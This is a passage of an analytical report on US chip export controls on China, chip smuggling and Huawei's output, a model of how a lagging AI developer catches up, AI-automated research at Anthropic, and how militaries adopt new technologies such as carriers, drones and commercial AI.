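Washington then relaxed its controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* places it two generations behind Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set in January. Officials would judge each application separately, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. The chips had to pass through the United States, where independent laboratories tested them and they incurred a 25% tariff.

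The Chinese government then became the obstacle. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason.

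Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. Although a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips, it appeared free to rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre.

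Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so the threshold is low enough to cover a training run of that size. Existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

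### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Epoch AI collected allegations that chips had left the legal supply chain, then corrected for false reports and undetected cases. It separately estimated the number of chips that dealers inside China were selling. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal chain and find a buyer, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and they do overlap. The size of the trade is still very uncertain, since the top of the range is more than five times the bottom.

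Customs records provide a partial check on chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. They don't show where the chips were, so a developer could have used smuggled chips in China or rented Blackwells in a neighbouring country.

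### How much China can make itself

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much less powerful, so they will supply less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents compared with 23 million). Other Chinese firms also make AI chips, so China's total is somewhat higher.

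Even this output depends partly on foreign parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. About a third of Huawei's chips for 2026 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. American controls also keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

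*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reaches a similar result on assumptions more favourable to Huawei. If Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its compute would still fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia is growing faster. The Council uses this result to argue against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output in raw processing power.

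### Whether the controls lengthened China's lag

Chinese executives say the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The president of the internet company Tencent said the rental rule of November 2026 "sets everyone back in China". Companies that want the restrictions lifted have an incentive to complain, but buyers would hardly go to smugglers for hundreds of thousands of chips if domestic ones were just as good.

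Chip export controls have had no obvious effect on the measured lag, which peaked in May 2024 and has been shorter since. One reason may be that China could still get advanced chips. Nvidia legally sold it slightly weakened versions of its best chips until late 2023, and smuggling and renting continued after that. The lag might also have been even shorter without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

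Under the waiting-time formula, halving a follower's compute adds roughly eight months to its wait if r is 3, five months if r is 6 and three months if r is 16. According to AI Futures Project, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If China would have had a quarter of America's compute without the controls, instead of about a seventh, the controls add roughly two and a half to six and a half months to its wait. This estimate is probably too low if Chinese companies spent less because there was little they could legally buy, and too high if their compute is growing quickly.

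The effect may also grow over time. RAND calculates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, the company's best in 2025. Such a cluster becomes harder to assemble and power as training runs get larger.

There is good evidence that Chinese buyers have turned to domestic chips. The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, almost 14 times as much. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s also shows that it will accept less compute now to depend less on American suppliers. But even before 2022 China had a policy of replacing foreign chips, and demand for AI chips rose everywhere, so the controls explain only part of Huawei's growth.

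Banning Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but restricting memory and chip-printing machines limits how many chips it can make for them. Futurum still expects Chinese AI processors to overcome foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030. Epoch's forecast is more convincing because it is based on estimates of the supply of each main component, whereas Futurum's relies heavily on revenue, which rises with price as well as computing power.

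Developers can also substitute better algorithms for chips. In Epoch's data, DeepSeek's V3.1, released in August 2025, scored about the same as Grok 3, which the American company xAI had introduced six months earlier, with roughly a hundredth of the training compute. A shortage of chips may have pushed DeepSeek towards efficient methods, but OpenAI, which had far more chips, was finding them too. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, also released that August, scored slightly higher than V3.1 with only a little more compute.

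## A model of how a follower catches up

A follower with fewer chips can make up part of the difference by borrowing from the leader. In Gan's model, the follower advances by a certain amount each month through its own research. It also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by taking up knowledge the leader has developed, whether from papers, new staff, distillation or theft. Gan uses these two assumptions to calculate how long a leader that halted would stay ahead.

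### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

In the simplest version, *a* is the follower's own progress per month, *d* is the share of the gap it closes each month by borrowing, and G is the capability gap. The follower's speed is a + dG. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed, so its rate of change is:

G′ = −(a + dG)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d)e^(−dt) − a/d

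The follower draws level at the time T when this reaches zero, which requires e^(dT) = 1 + dG₀/a. If u stands for dG₀/a, the ratio of borrowed to own progress at the halt, the catch-up time is:

T = ln(1 + u) / d

The original lag is shorter. A follower that was keeping pace with the leader was moving at a + dG₀ points a month, so its lag L was G₀/(a + dG₀) months. Dividing one by the other gives:

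T / L = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

This ratio is close to 1 for a follower that borrows almost nothing, and it rises without limit as u grows.

Suppose the follower is 60 points and six months behind the leader, so it has been advancing 10 points a month. About 2 of those points come from its own research and 8 from borrowing, equal to 13.3% of the gap each month. Now suppose the leader stops advancing.

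| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Borrowed progress per month | Own progress per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 35 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 19 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At its starting speed, the follower would have caught up in six months. But borrowing slows as less remains to borrow, and the last 19 points take as long as the first 41.

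### Where the twelve months come from

Gan assumed that a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which proposed a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months as judgments for a worked example. Gan then calculated how much of its progress the follower must borrow for both to be true. A catch-up time of twice the lag requires a u of about 3.9, so the borrowed share of progress, u/(1 + u), is about 80%.

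That share depends heavily on the lag. The table keeps the catch-up time at 12 months, and its last column shows how long the follower would need if borrowing stopped completely on the day of the halt.

| Lag before the halt | u | Borrowed share of progress | Catch-up time without borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 67 months |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 30 months |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 19 months |

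Nobody has measured the borrowed share directly, and measured lags for China in 2026 cover this whole range. The result therefore shows what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, but it is poor evidence of how much China borrows.

Gan's full model adds two kinds of acceleration. Compute doubles every six months, and better AI models make research more productive. Both speed up the follower's own research during the catch-up, so a smaller monthly share, 10.6%, produces the same 12 months. Borrowing supplies 81% of progress at the start.

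The calibrated follower is also very weak by itself, with its own research running at 13% of the leader's pace. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader could match that pace with 1.7% of its compute. By the same assumption, China, with about a seventh of America's compute, should manage about 38% of the leader's pace. When Gan tried followers whose own research ran at 27% and 42% of the leader's pace, keeping the six-month lag, they caught up in 9.1 and 7.6 months. If Chinese developers use their chips about as well as American developers do, eight months is a better guess for China than twelve. However, national totals are a crude guide to how much compute any one laboratory has, and Gan models a generic follower rather than China specifically.

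### A leader that slows down or speeds up

If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed v, the gap settles where the leader's progress equals the follower's:

G* = (v − a) / d

With the follower from the example above, the results are as follows.

| Leader's speed | Gap settles at | Lag | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points a month | 135 points | 6.8 months | 17 months |
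| 10 points a month | 60 points | 6.0 months | 12 months |
| 5 points a month | 22 points | 4.5 months | 7 months |
| 1 point a month | The follower overtakes after 16 months | | |

A follower can borrow from the leader only while it is behind, so it never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's full model, a leader normally spends half its compute on making models more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.86% and still stay ahead indefinitely. At 0.5%, with a quarter of its compute going to safety research, it would lose the lead after about 20 months. But a leader near the minimum would have almost no time to respond if anything went wrong, because its rival would be just behind.

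The lag grows only slightly when the leader speeds up. Doubling the leader's speed from 10 to 20 points a month more than doubles the gap but adds less than a month to the lag. A faster leader also leaves the follower more to borrow, so in the simple model the lag never settles above 1/d months, or 7.5 months here.

Real lags have exceeded this ceiling. Mistral's, for example, grew from about three months to more than a year. A follower that closed 13% of the gap every month could not have fallen that far behind while the leader advanced steadily. The borrowed share must therefore differ between followers, and it probably changes over time too. China's lag also exceeded the ceiling after GPT-4, although a single big release can temporarily push any follower's lag above it.

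### When the follower's compute grows

Growing compute shortens the catch-up time even if the capability gap stays the same. Gan considers two countries that agree to pause while their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year before resuming, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months.

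Compute grows sixteenfold in those two years, and the follower's own research becomes four times as fast. In the 60-point example, that would raise its own progress from 2 points a month to 8 and cut the catch-up time to about five months. The borrowing rate doesn't change, so a follower that relies on borrowing gains less from new chips than one that does its own research.

A follower that borrowed nothing and still kept pace would catch up to the leader's present level in exactly six months, because it would repeat the leader's path half a year later with the compute the leader had at each stage. Gan's figure of 4.4 months for a follower with the leader's present compute also assumes no borrowing.

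Gan uses the model to compare ways of slowing a follower. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time. Cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the borrowing rate, a stand-in for better security around algorithms, adds 2.9 months.

These figures assume the leader halts immediately. If it kept going for several years, halving the borrowing rate would have a much larger effect. In the simple example, the gap would gradually grow from 60 points to 120 and the lag from six months to twelve. Gan doesn't estimate what any of these measures would cost or whether a government could carry them out. Halving the borrowing rate for years would be difficult, given how soon outsiders have matched withheld methods.

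### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning. Anthropic's figures suggest that its own laboratory is moving in that direction. As Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports, the company found that its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large pieces under close direction. It worked with full autonomy in none of it. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as messages on Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

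The index measures who does the work, and research can be heavily automated without going much faster. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would finish only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this problem at Anthropic, where Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

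The pace of improvement in released models had not doubled by the spring either. On Epoch AI's index, the American frontier rose from 150 points in August 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, a rate of 16 to 17 points a year, compared with an average of about 14 since September 2024. Much of the rise in Claude's share of the work probably came after April, so progress may have accelerated since then without showing up in these scores.

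Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last number at 6.5, with efficiency measured on a logarithmic scale. A model that scores one ECI point higher must therefore make research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5), since that is enough to produce the next point.

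The best available estimate of the real figure is 9% a point. Anthropic engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies could not show that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point. Researchers would have had to become about ten times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4% a point.

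The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests, because it rests on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of ten times a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% they calculate from the engineers' reports. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the benefit per point has been increasing. Self-sustaining acceleration probably hasn't started, but the margin may be small. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that outsiders depend almost entirely on companies' patchy, voluntary disclosures and may be unable to detect an extreme acceleration in advance or rule it out.

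### Whether automated research would widen the lead

Cunningham and colleagues expect that small differences in technical skill could grow into large differences in power between companies or states. Gan's scenario shows how this could happen even if the lag stays the same. On its scale, 0 is an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, and covers the second half in about three months.

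At the start, a six-month lag equals about 0.06 on this scale. When the leader reaches 1, a follower still six months behind would be at 0.29, a gap about twelve times as large. The leader would then have AI better than any human scientist, while the follower would have a good automated engineer. For half a year, that difference could matter more than any lead in today's models.

The lag could grow or shrink, because nobody knows how borrowing would change. A follower with an automated engineer could reimplement a leaked method faster than human staff can, and it would have more to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same argument in reverse, that slower American progress would also slow China because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

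However, some borrowed ideas may be of little use without enough chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms for the first stage of training cut the compute required 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. After three years, small models would need about a third of the original compute and frontier models about a sixteenth. Gan's model omits this effect because it treats borrowing as independent of the follower's compute. If the estimates are right, chip controls both slow a follower's own research and reduce what it can gain from borrowing.

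A leader could also keep its best research model inside the company, so that rivals could not distil it. But it would then earn nothing from selling that model, which would slow its own growth. Cunningham and colleagues count such revenue as part of the feedback loop because it pays for more chips.

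## What a military needs before it can use a new technology

A state that matches the leader's AI still has to get its armed forces to use it. The British navy had the first aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a base for spotter planes that would help battleships aim. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they used the carrier as a moving airfield that could attack by itself. Horowitz (2018) uses this case in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* to argue that the effect of a technology usually depends more on how organisations use it than on the technology itself.

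### Cost and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, developed adoption-capacity theory to predict how quickly a military innovation spreads. He defines an innovation as a new way of fighting, such as carrier warfare, rather than a new machine. The prediction depends on how much money and organisational change the innovation requires. The money required depends on what each unit costs and whether the armed forces can build on commercial technology or have to develop everything themselves. Organisational change makes an innovation harder to adopt if it alters what a force regards as its main task or threatens the officers who run the force, as pilotless aircraft threaten fighter pilots.

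| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Spreads fast, so the first user's advantage is short | Spreads unevenly, and newer forces can overtake established ones |
| High cost | Rich states adopt, and others look to them for protection | Very few states adopt, so the first keeps its advantage for a long time |

A state that can't meet both requirements can wait for the price to fall, look for a way to counter the innovation, or rely on an ally that has adopted it. Canada, the Netherlands and Australia all ran small aircraft carriers after the Second World War, gave them up between 1968 and 1982, and relied on the American fleet. The Soviet Union had no such ally. It armed submarines and bombers with missiles to sink American carriers, and also tried for decades to build a carrier force, an attempt Horowitz considers a failure.

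Aircraft carriers are difficult to operate because a navy has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet at the same time. In 2018 Horowitz judged that the Chinese navy, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent at this. In November 2025 China commissioned its third carrier, with electromagnetic catapults that until then only one American carrier had. Its sailors still have to learn to use the catapults in large operations.

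Dreadnoughts were expensive, but navies that already ran battleships adopted them quickly. HMS Dreadnought cost only about a tenth more than the British battleships before it, and the same officers could command it in the same line of battle. Brazil had the money for dreadnoughts, but its navy was a weaker organisation. In November 1910, weeks after the second of its British-built dreadnoughts reached Rio de Janeiro, the crews mutinied against flogging, and the government then disabled the ships' guns. When Brazil offered both ships to the British fleet in 1917, Britain declined because they were in poor repair and lacked modern fire control.

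Nuclear weapons required a great deal of money but at first little reorganisation, because an air force that already flew heavy bombers could deliver them. The theory therefore expects rich industrial states to build them and other states to rely on an ally's protection. Yet Pakistan and North Korea built bombs, while West Germany and Japan, which were far richer, relied on American protection. A state's money and organisation are a much better guide to whether it can adopt a weapon than to whether it will want to.

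Organisational ability is also hard to measure in advance. Horowitz concedes that arguments from culture can be circular, because a force may prove it is open to change only by changing. He suggests signs that an observer could check beforehand, such as heavy research spending, a young organisation and a broad idea of its task. In an exchange with him about suicide bombing, Gilli and Gilli (*Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, 2015) argued instead that armed groups adopt a method when it solves a tactical problem for them.

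### Who acquired armed drones

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, built the first systematic dataset of which countries had drones. They tested several possible causes of having drones together, to separate the effect of need, such as a terrorist threat, from that of a country's technical ability.

States with territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which states got the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than regimes in between, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that each had its own reasons. In his work on AI, Horowitz offers one such reason for each: a democracy can keep its soldiers out of danger, and an autocrat who distrusts his own people can rely on fewer of them.

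In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann followed countries year by year from 1994 to 2019 and again found that threats only partly explain which ones get armed drones. Regime type made no clear difference until 2010, but after that non-democracies became more likely than democracies to get them, probably because China had begun selling them. According to DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020), only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and 11 of the 18 countries that the three researchers tracked from 2011 to 2019 bought from China.

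The United States could have supplied many of these buyers but chose not to. It follows the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement that restricts exports of missiles and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States loosened its reading of the agreement in July 2020 but still rarely exported armed drones. China never joined the agreement. The American think tank CNAS (2024) counted 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%.

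| Date | States with any drone | States with armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | About 41 | |
| End of 2010 | | 3 |
| December 2011 | At least 76 | |
| June 2017 | At least 90 | More than 30, including those still developing them |

The figures for 2004 and 2011 are US government counts reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Else Has Drones*, and those for 2017 come from CNAS (2017). Nearly ten years after the first American drone strike, almost no other state had an armed drone, although dozens had unarmed ones. Armed drones spread quickly once someone was willing to sell them. A state's own technical ability matters less when it can buy a Turkish drone for around $5 million, though it would still depend on the seller for parts and for the next version.

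### Why stealth fighters are harder to copy than battleships

Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that latecomers have an advantage, because they can copy what the leader spent years working out. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves time or money. Imperial Germany soon built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, while China has struggled to make jet fighters that rival American ones.

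The more critical parts a machine has, the more reliable each one must be. If a hypothetical aircraft has 1,000 critical parts and each works 99.99% of the time, all of them work together about 90% of the time. With 10,000 critical parts, the figure falls to 37%. The American F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts, though most are not critical. A country that stole a full set of drawings would still have to learn to make every critical part well enough. The Gillis point out in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. They also note that China's J-15 has had engine trouble.

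Much of the skill in making such parts is tacit. In an article for War on the Rocks, Andrea and Mauro Gilli quote former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." The Gillis told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that they therefore expect spying and reverse engineering to yield much less than in the past.

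Legal barriers may account for part of the delay that the Gillis attribute to complexity. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) lists export controls, intellectual property and nonproliferation treaties, and notes that states need such treaties only where technical difficulty isn't enough to stop a technology from spreading. It also criticizes the Gillis for saying little about the arms trade.

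India helps test both objections, because Western governments have been far more willing to sell to it than to China. India has been developing a jet engine, the Kaveri, since the 1980s, but its Tejas fighter still flies with an American one. American sanctions after India's 1998 nuclear tests slowed the work for some years, but they can't explain why it has taken four decades, so complexity is probably a barrier. The arms trade matters too, since India has bought advanced Rafale fighters from France that it could not have built.

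Horowitz calls stealth an outlier, uniquely hard to copy compared with other military technologies of the past few hundred years, which is a reason not to generalise from fighters. China has still made progress. Its first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, a far longer delay than Germany took to follow Dreadnought. Early J-20s used Russian engines, but later ones have Chinese engines. In December 2024 observers saw two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft flying, but outsiders can't tell how good they are.

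The Gillis' argument that complex weapons are hard to copy applies only partly to AI. A state that steals model weights has a finished product, whereas one that steals the drawings of an engine still has to build it. Complexity becomes a problem again when engineers try to fit the model into an aircraft and connect it to the radar, the radio and the weapons.

### Electricity, submarines and the industrial base

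Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that AI should be compared with electricity, a general-purpose technology, and not with aircraft carriers or stealth fighters. A general-purpose technology has uses almost everywhere, keeps improving for decades, and brings its full benefits only after people improve other things to go with it. Factories, for example, gained most from electricity after they gave each machine its own motor.

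Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to change armed forces slowly and in many small ways, to raise the output of the factories that supply them, and to favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry. A single weapon may need only one group of specialists, but electrifying a whole army takes electricians in every branch, suppliers for every part and technical standards that match the civilian ones.

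Military electrification took decades. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had its first radio sets in 1900 and a patchy worldwide network by 1914, but the German air force did not have complete radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers feared that orders from shore would weaken their authority aboard ship. Submarines spread faster. The United States introduced what most people consider the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them.

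Skilled people were also scarce. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army had preferred direct current for its coastal forts, but it eventually accepted the alternating current that civilian power companies used because of the cost of running separate systems.

Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia to test whether industry explains who benefits. The Russian armed forces tried hard to electrify. They trained scientists and subsidised companies, and their electric mines were advanced enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its engineers depended on imported parts, such as high-voltage transformers, which the First World War cut off. At Tannenberg in 1914, one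 of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans, who could read Russian orders sent by radio, took about 100,000 prisoners.

Russia did much better with submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some of them as good as any abroad, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. If poverty, bad organisation or a conservative military culture explained Russia's trouble with radios, it should have held back submarines too. Ding and Dafoe attribute the difference to how broad a range of industries each technology required.

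The comparison covers only one pair of countries. It includes the 15 merchant ships that British submarines sank in the Baltic and the eight that Russia's best class sank, but only a handful of British boats operated there, from Russian ports, so the totals are weak evidence of which navy was better. Russia had also bought several early submarines from American and German builders, and its later boats depended on German engines. Submarines may therefore have been easier to import rather than less dependent on industry. Historians also blame Russia's defeat at Tannenberg on poor supply and on two generals who failed to coordinate. Still, the evidence suggests that Russia wanted working telephones for its army but could not supply them, so lack of interest is an unlikely explanation.

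### Two predictions about military AI

Horowitz also compares AI with electricity, but he drew a different conclusion in 2018. He expected military AI to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between states if companies kept driving AI development and the algorithms that armed forces wanted were close to civilian ones. Railways, which helped armies mass troops, had spread that way. Merchants wanted them for freight, so dense networks appeared in many countries and no army kept an advantage for long.

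He also described how military AI might spread more slowly. Software that coordinates a whole battle has no obvious civilian counterpart, military systems need extra protection against hacking and deliberate deception, and training the best models might cost too much for most states. Early adopters would then keep their advantage for longer.

Ding and Dafoe object that Horowitz's fast scenario treats a technology as adopted too soon. An army with one electric generator has not electrified, and armed forces may absorb a technology slowly even when it progresses rapidly. Electrification took off in American factories in the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions. Counting from the AI breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the same delay would put the full military effect around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that such delays have become shorter over time, so the 2050s are closer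 to an upper estimate than a forecast.

Horowitz mostly describes how soon other states get a capability, and Ding and Dafoe how soon a military uses it throughout its forces, so the two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Military AI could follow the pattern Comin and Mestieri found for civilian technologies, reaching poorer states early but being used much less there. The main disagreement is about who gains. If most of the benefit comes from a few commercial products, a weaker state can get it by buying them, but the state with the most engineers gains more if the benefit comes from thousands of small adaptations.

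### Autonomous drones in Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine should favour fast adoption, since both armies can see what works and have urgent reasons to copy it. By October 2025, tens of thousands of drones were in use at the front. But Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez that month that people still controlled most of them remotely and that the drones were not really cooperating with one another.

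The autonomy that did spread is narrow. A pilot picks a target on a screen, and software keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often breaks the radio link. More advanced versions also search for the target. In autumn 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker claimed that its Scout drone could find and attack targets without an operator. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that used an Nvidia processor to do much the same.

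These dates suggest a delay of less than two years, but the true delay is uncertain. A Russian manufacturer had earlier claimed that its Lancet drone had some automatic target recognition, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate. An army may also use a device for months before its enemy captures one. During the same period, Russian units began to steer drones through long fibre-optic cables, and Ukrainian units were doing so within about a year. Radio jammers can't affect these cables, which work without any AI, so they reduced the need for autonomous guidance on many missions.

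Adoption-capacity theory explains this pattern fairly well. Guidance software for the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight is cheap and barely changes the pilot's job. A swarm, in which many drones share information and divide up targets, would require much more. Scharre points out that armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander can direct 10,000 soldiers. Software could perhaps direct 10,000 drones, but an army would have to reorganize its units and decide what its officers still control. Scharre expects that change to take several decades.

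The war in Ukraine supports the argument about industry less clearly. Ukraine has a much smaller industrial base than the United States, but it has many programmers and easy access to foreign parts. Russia could put American-designed processors in its drones despite sanctions. Both armies have so far been able to import much of what their own industries don't make, but they risk the problem Russia faced in 1914, when the First World War stopped its imports of electrical parts.

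### Chinese military tenders

In his Modern War Institute essay, Dotterrer cites an argument by Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute that China treats military AI as a contest over adoption. China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to bring commercial techniques into the armed forces through an initial purchase, follow-on contracts and experiments with doctrine. Ding and Dafoe were more doubtful, citing a 2013 book that found weak links between China's military and its civilian information technology industry.

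Procurement records suggest that those links have since become stronger. The Chinese military publishes many of its tenders and contract awards. CSET examined 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that state-owned defence groups remained leading suppliers, but many young private firms were also winning contracts. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's open-weight models.

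A tender shows that an office wanted to buy something, but not whether the supplier delivered, the system worked or soldiers used it after the first demonstration. The most sensitive purchases probably never appear in public records, and many of the published ones may come from research institutes with no combat role. China's armed forces were clearly buying commercial AI within months of its release, but the records can't establish how much they had changed the way they operate.

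### Commercial models in the American armed forces

The oldest large American case is Project Maven, which began in 2017 with software to analyse drone video. Horowitz thought it would be fairly easy to adopt, because it helped existing analysts and threatened nobody's career. It grew into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and suggests targets, and NATO bought a version in 2025. CSET reported in 2024 that an army corps using Maven in exercises had needed only about 20 people to match the output of a targeting staff of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Even this relatively easy case took about seven years from the first contract to results on that scale.

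The Pentagon was faster to buy language models. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened a website on which roughly three million military and civilian staff could use a version of Google's Gemini. Dotterrer reports that the department then told its offices to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that deadline makes a model available, but staff may use it every hour or never, and the Pentagon's own announcements are a poor guide to which is more common.

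Dotterrer, who was in the first group of officers in the US Army's AI Scholars programme, describes why a military may be slow to use AI it already has access to. The programme trains officers in machine learning and sends them back to adapt models to military problems. Its graduates have fared worse in promotions than the army as a whole, because four years of study and technical work leave them too little time for the posts that promotion boards expect. In December 2025 the army created a separate career track for AI officers, which may help. But the problem closely resembles that of the electrician-sergeants, because technology companies can offer these officers far higher pay.

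The US commitment to military AI looks weaker in the defence budget than in speeches. Scharre estimates that AI receives about 1% of that budget. Horowitz gives the X-47B as an example of organisational resistance. This experimental drone could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot, but the navy passed over an armed drone based on it and chose one that refuels piloted aircraft.

| Case | Purchase | Trial | Routine use |
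|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous guidance in Ukraine and Russia | Both armies | Both armies, in combat | People still steered most drones in October 2025 |
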